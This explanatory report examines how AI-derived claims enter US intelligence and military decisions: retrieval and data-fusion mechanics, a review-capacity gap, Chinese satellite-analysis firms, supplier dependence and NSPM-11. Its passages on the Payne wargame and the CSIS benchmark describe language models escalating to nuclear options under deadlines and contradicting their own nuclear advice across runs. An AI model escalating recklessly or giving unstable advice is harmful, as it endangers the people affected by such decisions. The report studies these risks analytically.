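# Checking AI-derived knowledge before military and intelligence leaders act on it

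## How AI systems produce knowledge, and why people cannot review it all

Governments use the word "intelligence" to mean information that a state gathers and interprets so that its leaders can decide with less uncertainty. Martin describes it as a kind of delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article for the research centre of the CIA (the main US foreign intelligence agency). A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so an intelligence service collects and interprets the information for them.

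Computers have helped with this for decades. Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, recalls that agencies used simple machine learning and computer vision to search data from technical collection and to spot irregularities in overhead images. Such a program might mark part of a photograph for a person to look at. Many newer systems produce a complete sentence or a labelled list entry, such as "this ship is carrying missile parts", "this building is a command post" or "this piece of code has a flaw that an attacker could use". An *AI-derived claim* is a statement about the world that an AI system produced or materially shaped. If an analyst writes every word of her assessment herself but has read a machine's summary of forty reports instead of the reports, her conclusion is also an AI-derived claim.

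Armed forces and intelligence services have begun to act on claims from AI systems, which produce them faster than people can check them.

### From collection to finished intelligence

US intelligence agencies have organised their work as a cycle for more than 80 years. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) divides this cycle into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* adds a production step before dissemination.

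For example, an intelligence service might suspect that a merchant ship is carrying missile parts. In collection, a satellite photographs the quay, an antenna picks up a call from the harbour office, and a paid source passes on what a crane driver told him. In processing, which makes this material readable, a linguist translates the call and an imagery analyst measures the crates. In analysis, someone with access to all the material weighs the pieces against each other and writes a judgement. In production, editors and managers turn the draft into a report, and in dissemination, the service sends it to the people who asked for it.

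A person read the material at almost every handover, and these readers caught errors even though nobody called this review. A linguist might notice that a man on the phone was joking, or an imagery analyst might see that a shadow made crates look longer than they were.

Analysis also went through formal review. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recounts how US agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence Community Directive 203 lists nine of them, including a requirement that analysts describe the sources and methods behind a judgement, with their strengths and limitations. A draft may also need coordination with other agencies, a check of its sources and a manager's approval. *Finished intelligence* is analysis that has passed review and gone to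 decision-makers, as opposed to raw reporting.

AI has sped up some of these stages far more than others. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a program that automatically identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. This lets analysts concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The essay also describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for coordination, source checks and approval. Formal review therefore still runs at human speed, but people no longer do much of the informal reading they used to do along the way.

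Some CIA writers would go further and abandon the sequence. Grunspan and her co-authors propose running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, with officers moving from gathering and processing data to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. There is a case for this, since the cycle dates from when information was scarce. But a process without handovers has no natural point for someone to stop and read, so its designers have to add one.

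### How a language model arrives at a claim

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses one to summarise open-source material, such as news, broadcasts and social media, and to answer users' questions through a chatbot. Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, stresses in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that OSIRIS does not produce analytic products and only helps a specialist make sense of the volume of material.

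Agencies do not publish their systems' designs, but the usual method for searching a large collection, open or classified, is well known. Suppose an analyst asks what the suspect ship unloaded in March.

1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts every document into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. The software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers lie closest to it, say the nearest twenty, from among those the analyst has clearance to see.
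3. It places the question and the twenty passages together in the model's input.
4. The model generates an answer one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given everything in its input and everything it has written so far, and the software selects one of the likely ones.
5. In systems that work as "agents", the model also writes new search queries. The software runs them, adds the results to the input and repeats the loop, sometimes dozens of times, before the answer appears.

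No step in this sequence checks the answer against what happened at the quay. The system's closest evidence is the twenty passages, and errors can arise both in selecting them and in writing an answer from them. The passage ranked twenty-first, which was left out, may have reported that the ship changed its name in February. The summary can turn "may have unloaded" into "unloaded" or treat two ships with the same name as one. The model may also add a detail that none of the passages contains, because such details are common in similar texts. A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is a *hallucination*. The definition includes unsupported statements because an invented detail will sometimes turn out to be right, even though the analyst had no grounds for it.

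When a system draws on classified material, two analysts with different clearances can ask it the same question and get different answers in equally confident prose, because step 2 gave the model different passages for each analyst.

Footnotes identify the passages that the system attached to a sentence, but someone still has to read those passages to check whether they support the sentence.

### How a data-fusion system builds a list

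The other kind of system turns images, signals and records into a list of objects or targets. The best-known military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies computer vision to imagery from operations. Individual systems differ, but data fusion works roughly as follows.

A vision model scans each image, draws a box around anything that resembles an object it was trained to find, and adds a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.83". Other software converts the box's position into map coordinates, with a margin of error. A direction-finding station reports a radio signal from the same district, usually with a larger margin of error. To work out whether the vehicle in the image sent the signal, the system compares place, time and movement, and links the two if they agree closely enough. If the radio fix is accurate to within 300 metres and four trucks are inside that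 radius, the link is partly a guess, but the list the system produces may not show this.

Once linked, the pieces of evidence raise or lower the probability that the object is what the label says. A common way to do this is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often launchers produce this evidence ÷ how often other trucks produce it)

Suppose one truck in fifty in the district is a launcher, so the starting odds are 1 to 49. The vision model marks 90% of launchers and wrongly marks 5% of other trucks, so a mark multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%. If 60% of launchers and 6% of other trucks send the kind of radio signal that is then detected, the signal multiplies the odds by 10, to 180 to 49. The list now shows a launcher with a probability of about 79%.

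The multiplication is correct only if the two kinds of error are unrelated. If the trucks that the vision model mistakes for launchers are mostly army cranes, and army cranes carry the same radio as launchers, then detecting the radio adds almost no information. The correct figure would stay near 27%, but the entry in the list would still show 79%.

AI systems also draw on records such as building ownership, earlier sightings and lists of known military sites. A law-enforcement project gives a public example of how much data one system might combine. In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies about a platform that would apply generative AI to billions of communications, location, financial and social media records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*. Investigators would query it in ordinary language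 and get back timelines, maps and graphs of who is connected to whom. The agency called the request market research and has not committed to buying anything.

Finally, the system ranks the objects and lists those above some threshold. Each row is an AI-derived claim that an object of a given type is at a given place at a given time. The row often lacks its *provenance*, the record of where the claim and its data came from and what happened to them along the way. Without that record, a reviewer who sees "79%" cannot find the army cranes.

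### Verification, validation and interpretation

People use the terms for checking loosely, but the differences between them matter in practice. *Verification* means finding out whether a particular claim is true and supported by its sources. *Validation* means finding out whether a system is reliable enough for a stated use. *Interpretation* means working out what a verified claim means for a decision and how sure one can be of it.

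In the ship example, verification means checking whether the ship unloaded missile parts in March. Validation means checking whether the system identifies cargo well enough for a particular purpose, such as choosing which ships to inspect. The definition includes "a stated use" because a system could be good enough for choosing ships to inspect but not for choosing ships to sink. Interpretation starts once the cargo is established, and means working out why the buyer wanted the parts. The buyer may be preparing an attack or replacing old stock that has rusted.

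Defence engineers use two of these words differently. To them, verification means checking whether a system was built to its specification, and validation means checking whether it is fit for its intended use. Suppose a contract requires a vehicle detector to find 90 out of 100 vehicles in a reference set of desert photographs. If the detector does so, the engineers have verified it. If a brigade then takes it to a forested border in winter and it finds only half the vehicles there, it fails validation by either definition. Even if it had passed both checks, nobody would yet have checked whether the object it marked at 06:40 this morning is a launcher. An officer who hears that a system is "verified" therefore learns that it met its specification, but not whether the claim in front of him is true.

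The intelligence world does not use these terms consistently either. The Cipher Brief's essay on the speed of AI lists questions that CIA analysts are working through, including how to source and "validate" AI-assisted analysis. In the terms above, that question is about verification, because analysts are checking a piece of analysis. Another question, how analysts should distinguish machine synthesis from human judgement, is partly about provenance.

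### How far adoption has gone

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said at an event in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. OODA Loop's *CIA Is Trusting AI to Help Analyze Intel From Human Spies* calls it "autonomous", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was "written without human involvement".

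That phrase refers only to the writing. Neither Defense One nor Semafor reports what the document was about, who received it, or whether an officer checked it before it went out. A machine-drafted report that three people review is very different from one that nobody reads before the president does, and the public accounts fit either. The Cipher Brief's essay asserts that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it names none.

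Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. The Decoder describes them as tests, in areas that include data processing and translation, so the number is a poor guide to how many systems analysts now depend on. Semafor reports that he plans to put AI "coworkers" inside all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis told the event that they will not do the analysts' thinking, but will help draft key judgements and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. That comparison is part of a reviewer's job, so the plan brings AI into the checking as well as the writing. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

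More recently, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* on 30 June that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. Under a new framework, the CIA made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. He did not say how many involve AI. He said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and added that good intelligence still requires good judgement and that only people can decide which path to follow. He did not say how many people would do the checking.

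The NSA has moved in the same direction for some time. By mid-2024 more than 7,000 of its analysts had begun using generative AI tools, as its director told an industry event that Defense One (2024) covered. In 2026 the pace picked up:

- In the spring the general who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command set up a task force to put commercial models on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.
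- In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it wanted access to all the AI models on the market, as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) relates. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, adds that the NSA is taking a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing new models.
- In September its cybersecurity chief said that AI would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.
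- A reorganisation with a mission centre for AI was to begin in October and reach full capacity in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

Agencies can lose access to an AI model. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that changes models has to validate again, because an error rate measured on one model does not carry over to its replacement.

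### The review gap

Official figures on how much data these agencies take in are hard to find. The number in circulation, from The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft reform, is that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles US satellite imagery and maps, was ingesting 70,000 new data points a second as of 2023, or about six billion a day. The essay doesn't cite a source for this number or define a data point, so the number is reliable only to an order of magnitude at most.

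Reviewers read claims rather than data points. Suppose a system produces 2,000 claims a day and an office has 20 qualified reviewers. Each reviewer has six working hours left after meetings and administration, and a proper check takes 30 minutes, so each can check 12 claims a day. The office's *review capacity*, the number of claims that qualified people can properly check in a given time, is therefore 240 claims a day, or 12% of the output. The other 1,760 go unchecked. After a month of 20 working days, the backlog is 35,200 claims, which would take the office another 147 working days to clear even if the system produced nothing more.

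This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking a claim takes half an hour. At ten minutes a claim, the office covers 36% of the output, and at two hours it covers 3%. Kosiba said in August that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models put out. He was speaking of compliance with the law, but if a service applied the same standard to accuracy, its coverage would fall from 12% to 6% with two separate checks of each claim, and to 4% with three.

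The obvious remedy is to hire. Reading everything in the example would take 167 reviewers, or 147 more than the office has, and a large agency could conceivably find them. The trouble is that the 2,000 does not stay put. To double a system's output, an agency runs more copies of it on more chips, or installs a faster model. To double the reviewers' output, it has to recruit, clear and train twice as many people, and they must know enough about missile parts or Farsi to notice a mistake. Here is what happens if the office adds ten reviewers a year, a generous rate, while output doubles annually:

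| | Claims a day | Reviewers | Claims reviewed | Share reviewed | Unread each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,000 | 20 | 240 | 12% | 1,760 |
| After 1 year | 4,000 | 30 | 360 | 9% | 3,640 |
| After 2 years | 8,000 | 40 | 480 | 6% | 7,520 |
| After 3 years | 16,000 | 50 | 600 | 3.75% | 15,400 |

The annual doubling is an assumption, but the office would fall behind at any growth above 50% in the first year. A shortage of computing power may also be holding output down now. The Cipher Brief's *Dead Drop*, citing the New York Times, reported in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies could not get enough advanced chips to run the newest AI tools, and that the White House had approved a classified request for $9 billion of computing infrastructure. This limit will ease as the chips arrive, but no comparable investment in reviewers has been announced.

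In 2018, the NSA's research director, Deborah Frincke, was already arguing that as the government deploys more AI, it needs more analysts to "say yea or nay" to the results (National Archives, *NSA Research Director Wants 'Accelerated AI' to Augment Human Analysis*, 2018).

The 20 reviewers in the example could also work faster, but to get through all 2,000 claims they would have 3.6 minutes for each, enough to read the claim and perhaps glance at one source. At that speed, their approval would mostly show that they agreed with the machine, and people already tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias.

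Most claims arguably do not need half an hour of review, since many repeat each other and many never influence a decision. The Cipher Brief's essay on speed puts the recent air campaign against Iran at roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, with AI synthesising the targeting data. Giving each target half an hour would take 29 reviewers, which the US armed forces could easily provide. But each target rests on several claims, such as what the building is, who uses it, whether they still do, and who lives next door. Giving half an hour to each of five claims per target would take 143 reviewers. Whether reviewers can keep up therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a claim.

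The count also leaves out claims that no one sees. Agencies use AI to sort material before an analyst opens it. An official explains the method in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*. A trained person marks some documents as important or unimportant, a model learns from those marks, and the model then sorts the much larger remainder. Each time the model sets a document aside, it implicitly claims that the document is not worth reading. If it sets aside a million intercepts and is wrong about one in ten thousand, analysts will miss a hundred that mattered, and no backlog will include them.

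Suppose 3% of the claims that reach the office are false, or 60 a day. Reviewers who pick their 240 claims at random will come across about seven of the false ones. The other 53 stay in the system, where analysts can find them and other software can use them.

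## What a state gains and risks when AI speeds up discovery

Agencies tolerate a backlog of unread claims because some are very valuable at first but lose most of that value with time. If a service learns on Monday that a ship is carrying missile parts, customs officers can open the crates on Tuesday, but by Friday the crates will be on trucks. The backlog also contains false claims, and rivals can buy much the same software.

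### Earlier warning, wider coverage and faster planning

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, labelled satellite images of American aircraft massing at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar spread on social media, along with details of two aircraft carriers heading to the region. The images and details came from MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that uses AI to analyse satellite images, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* says automatic labelling has cut the time needed to identify bases and equipment from hours to minutes.

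That gives only limited early warning, because a build-up shows what a state can do, and its leaders may not yet have decided to do it. MizarVision also claims to have followed American escalation "months in advance" of the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the operation took Beijing by surprise. A firm that reports every build-up will have reported the ones that end in war, but that doesn't show it can tell them apart from the rest.

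Wider coverage is easier to document. One example, besides the NSA's translation of more than 90 languages, is the release of the US government's files on the Kennedy assassinations. Experts had expected the search for passages that should stay secret to take many months or even years. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said in June 2025 that AI had scanned the files far faster than people used to, MarketBeat reported. The speed of the scan doesn't show how many sensitive passages it missed. Satellites also produce too many images for people to review. Chinese state media say that satellites run by the company Chang Guang can revisit any place up to 40 times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried. Someone watching 100 bases at that rate would have 4,000 pictures a day.

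The effect on planning is harder to judge. According to The Cipher Brief, the air campaign against Iran covered about 342 targets a day, and AI compiled the targeting data. Without a figure for how many targets planners could have covered on their own, nobody can say how much of that pace came from AI.

A state can also use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software before an adversary exploits them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon has stayed interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, while fighting the company in court. This defensive use may help explain that interest.

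### How harmless facts combine into a secret

Most ships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and most aircraft do something similar. Hobbyists collect and publish these signals. Warships can switch off their broadcasts, but the vessels and planes that serve them often keep broadcasting.

Suppose someone wants to find an aircraft carrier that has stopped broadcasting. One satellite picture covers a square 20 kilometres across, and the carrier can travel at 30 knots in any direction over open sea.

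| What the searcher knows | Area left, in square nautical miles | Pictures to search |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier passed through a strait 24 hours ago | 1,630,000 | 14,000 |
| A supply ship slowed down in mid-ocean six hours ago, as if to refuel another ship | 102,000 | 870 |
| A transport plane's heading rules out all but one-twelfth of that circle | 8,500 | 73 |

Nobody would classify the supply ship's speed or the plane's heading, but together they cut the search from 14,000 pictures to 73, which a vision model can scan in minutes. Security officials call this the mosaic effect, and it causes them trouble because they usually decide what to protect one document at a time. Patient people could always find one carrier this way, but software can do it for every ship at sea, every hour.

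The method also carries errors from one inference to the next. If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. For example, the supply ship may have slowed because of an engine fault, but the vision model will still search the 73 pictures and may well mark a large tanker as a carrier.

MizarVision says it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou firm, claims that within a few days in late January and early February it cross-checked ship and flight data, located more than 100 US warships and recorded more than 100,000 movements. The last number may be less impressive than it sounds. If a "movement" is a single position report, 100 ships reporting every ten minutes will produce 100,000 in a week.

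The same mechanism works against spies. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, points out in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that nearly all the data a security service holds on people's movements is innocuous, and that until now sorting it took too much labour to be worthwhile. In Mulligan's example, scores of people in a city drop a paper cup on the street every day, and once in a while the cup contains a memory card for an agent to pick up. No service can investigate every piece of litter, and a list of suspected intelligence officers isn't enough to identify the agent either. But a camera network that matches the litter to the list would let the service investigate every cup a suspected officer drops, which might expose the agent.

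### What the Chinese firms can really do

Sceptics say that MizarVision's publicity made it look far more capable than it is. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology in February that he was "100% sure" the viral pictures did not come from Chinese satellites. He attributed them to American and European ones. Satellite orbits are public, so the time and viewing angle of a picture show which satellites could have taken it. Hu also thought the pictures were too sharp for a Chinese satellite. If the sceptics are right, MizarVision, which has no satellites, added labels to other people's photographs and let the public overestimate what it could do.

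The House Select Committee on China, which rarely agrees with Chinese academics, accepted Hu's conclusion in a letter of 13 April. The letter is only partly independent corroboration, though Pekingnology treats it as fully so, because it quotes Hu as evidence. It also cites a new simulation by a satellite expert, which pointed to Airbus as the likely source. Airbus replied that the letter contained many inaccuracies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes that MizarVision also buys a lot of Chinese imagery, which is compatible with Hu's view because Hu was discussing particular pictures.

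The Wall Street Journal could not verify MizarVision's claims. Jing'an posted, then deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers during the opening strikes on Iran. US officials and former intelligence analysts doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate such communications. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after missing the Maduro operation and that the firms' publicity was one way to deal with it.

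All this makes the firms seem less capable, but the risk remains. A commander who wants to hide aircraft has much the same problem whoever owns the satellite. If MizarVision found aircraft using Western images it had bought, a state with no satellites could do the same.

It is less clear whether Iran used the results. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its sanctions of 8 May accuses MizarVision of publishing images of US military activity. It accuses two other Chinese companies, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang, of supplying imagery to Iran or collecting it at Iran's request. ABC News reported, and Army Recognition repeated, a US defence intelligence view that Iranian forces refined their targeting with MizarVision's images. The Wall Street Journal could not establish whether or how Iran used Chinese imagery. The claim that Iran used it therefore rests on the word of US officials,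 who have published little of their evidence.

### False claims and forced decisions

If an Iranian air-defence commander had believed the B-2 recording, he might have moved his radars to cover a route that no bomber was flying. Governments acted on false intelligence long before language models existed. In the best-known case, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of false intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

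AI makes false intelligence easier to produce. A paid source who has run out of secrets can give a language model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his ministry and his own past reports, and ask for something plausible to sell. Mulligan, who describes this trick, adds that convincing false photographs and documents used to require the help of an intelligence agency, but now anyone can make them.

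A rival's speed can also push a state into acting before it has finished checking. Asked whether adversaries were passing intelligence to Tehran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that US forces were aware of it and "move things around". Suppose the other side needs one hour to find and target parked aircraft, but confirming a warning of such an attack takes three hours. The base commander must either move the aircraft on an unconfirmed warning or leave them in place and risk losing them. If he moves them, the other side sees unexplained activity at an air base and must also decide quickly how to respond.

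*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when time is running out. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a stated deadline. Payne scored each move on a scale that ran from surrender, through 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the highest level OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached had a median of 175, compared with 900 in games with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. In one of the eight, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the last turn.

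There were only a few games, and the deadlines came with different crisis stories, which may account for some of the change. Payne's deadlines also differ from the base commander's problem because they marked the point at which a loss became final. The models went through the same stages of reflection, forecast and decision every turn, with or without a deadline. The results are therefore evidence of what a player does when it is about to lose for good, and only indirect evidence of how haste affects judgement.

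### An experiment with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, tested how steady such advice is. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In each escalation scenario, the model chooses what a nuclear-armed state should do from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The team named real countries as the decision-maker and added sentences to some versions, for instance that the state's survival was at stake. This produced 9,514 prompts across the study's four subjects, which also included arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.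 Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option, nearly always a threat, in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of answers. The rate of choosing any nuclear option varied widely with the country the adviser worked for, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The added sentences changed that rate by at most eight percentage points.

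The models often disagreed with themselves, which is the more useful result for anyone who has to check such advice. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek that figure was 42%, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where its answers were split this way. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. Asking five times exposes the problem, but matching answers can still be wrong. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

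It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to a real crisis. The models answered a single multiple-choice question and could not consult allies or ask for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether generals would be steadier. All prompts were in English, and the results hold only for the model versions tested. These included GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already followed with GPT-5.6 when the study appeared.

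Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a "temperature" of 1, a setting that leaves a good deal of chance in how each word is chosen. An agency could lower it to get more repeatable answers, but those answers would be no better supported.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government that relies on commercial models can lose access to them if the supplier objects to a task or if another part of the government objects to the supplier. The United States had both problems with the same company in 2026.

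The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. In August a California court threw out one designation because it was retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

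The appeals court's reasoning bears on the risk of depending on a commercial AI supplier. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found this fear reasonable and did not require Anthropic to have hostile intent. The judges also gave weight to Anthropic training the model and being able, in theory, to push updates to it, which would be true of almost any commercial supplier.

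Seventeen former senior officials asked the court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The two sides disagree about who endangers the supply, but both assume that losing a model like this would be harmful.

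A separate episode illustrates how suddenly access can end. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off its two most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 that same month. Anthropic said on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*. An office that had replaced its translators with one of these models would have had to work for 18 days without the translators or the model.

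Satellite imagery has the same weakness. During the Iran war, an American satellite operator indefinitely withheld pictures of the region at the US government's request. Bill Greer, who co-founded a nonprofit satellite service, told the Wall Street Journal that Iran could still get what it needed from Chinese companies, while the public was "getting cut out". Those who lose access include people who want to check a government's claims about a strike.

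### Losing the people who can doubt a result

A linguist who spends ten years translating smugglers' phone calls learns to tell when a smuggler is joking. If software translates the calls from her first day, she may never learn this, and in ten years the office may have nobody who can tell when the software has missed a joke. Because this loss is gradual and hard to measure, the office may not notice it.

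Mulligan writes that case officers, the people who recruit and run agents, often know little about AI. An officer who hears a contact mention extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, may not realise that it is valuable and so fail to report it. Similarly, an analyst who has forgotten what a normal cargo list looks like might not recognise and report a strange one.

Mulligan also gives a reason to keep using human judgement even where the software is good. If an officer asks an AI system to plan a route that will shake off surveillance, the other side can run a similar system and predict the route. Mulligan therefore advises officers to rely partly on their own idiosyncratic choices, which they can only do if they still know how to plan a route themselves.

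### How China's military weighs the same bargain

Chinese military researchers have published a fair amount on this, and much of it would be familiar to US officials. The fullest public survey is *Artificial Eyes*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence. It covers articles, patents and purchasing records from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and China's defence industry.

In November 2023, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science said generative AI could help analysts of foreign defence technology by finding relationships in large bodies of data, introducing them to unfamiliar technical fields, and suggesting alternative scenarios when they were stuck on one explanation. They also worried that rivals would use it to forge technical documents, and that it handles uncertain or biased information poorly. They proposed introducing it gradually and evaluating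 the effect, alternating human and machine steps, and developing ways to trace and verify its output.

Other PLA writers are also divided between optimism and caution, sometimes within a single paper. A team that adapted Meta's Llama model for open-source military intelligence claimed in June 2024 that such a system could support command decisions, but also wrote that current language models hallucinate too badly for direct use in this work. A February 2024 article predicted major gains from putting ChatGPT-like systems into command and control, but warned that their limits could have catastrophic consequences.

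Development has continued despite this caution. In December 2024 a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on a military model trained on sources ranging from agents' reports to intercepted signals, for use in every phase of intelligence work. Recorded Future judges that the PLA rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025 and is probably using them for intelligence, though it bases the second judgement on a contractor's sales claim. None of these writings is official policy, and people who sell or develop such tools have reason to exaggerate.

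China's regulators have created a risk for the country by requiring AI models to conform to Communist Party ideology. A model that avoids unwelcome conclusions will err in the same direction every time, and leaders who like the conclusions it does reach are unlikely to have them checked.

### Is it more dangerous to wait or to skip the checks?

In his June speech, Ratcliffe argued that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. He said that the country that makes the best use of technology will determine the global future, and that under the agency's old purchasing rules, a new tool was out of date by the time officers received it.

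Ratcliffe's evidence is a list of successes: special forces who reached Maduro within four minutes of landing, more than 120 aircraft that flew into Iran and out again in June 2025, and the rescue of an airman shot down over Iran. He credits technology for the rescue but does not say that AI contributed to any of the three. He is also an agency director choosing his own examples. A bigger problem for the argument is that he says the picture before the Maduro raid "had to be crystal clear" because the window was so short. The operation depended on having the facts right before anyone moved, which is a reason to check them early.

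The Pentagon bases its competition argument on what rivals are doing. In its December report on China's military, it said that Chinese satellite companies had business exchanges with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but gave no details. OTH Intelligence Group, a consulting firm, told a congressional commission in 2024 that China could find and track US ships better than before. This is decent evidence that American forces will have less time to react, but it doesn't show that they would do better by acting on unchecked claims.

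The opposing argument is that the danger comes from speed without checking. Its support comes from the Iraq war, simulated crises, warnings from specialists (some of them Chinese), and a simple calculation. The office in the earlier example had 2,000 claims a day, 60 of them false, and its reviewers did not catch 53 of the false ones. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, 113 false claims a day get through.

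The number of true claims also doubles, so the increase in false ones does not by itself mean the state is worse off. Suppose an agency acts on every claim and 3% are false. For every 100 claims, it benefits from 97 and is harmed by three, so it loses overall only if a false claim does more than about 32 times as much harm as a true one does good. A pointless search of a cargo ship does far less harm than that, but a missile fired at a family home or a nuclear alert over a flock of birds could do more. If 20% of the claims are false, the threshold drops to four times, and an agency that checks nothing cannot know whether its error rate is 3% or 20%.

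## Decide how much checking a claim needs before anyone acts on it

An agency has to decide which of its claims to check even if it doesn't know whether 3% or 20% of them are false. American and allied rules cover in detail how AI systems are tested and who is accountable for them, but they rarely specify when someone must check a particular statement a system has produced.

### What NSPM-11 requires

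President Trump signed the main American rule on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It has four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
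- Adaptation: they should take commercial or open-source tools from a range of suppliers and fit them to the task, and build their own where commercial ones won't do.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No supplier may be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

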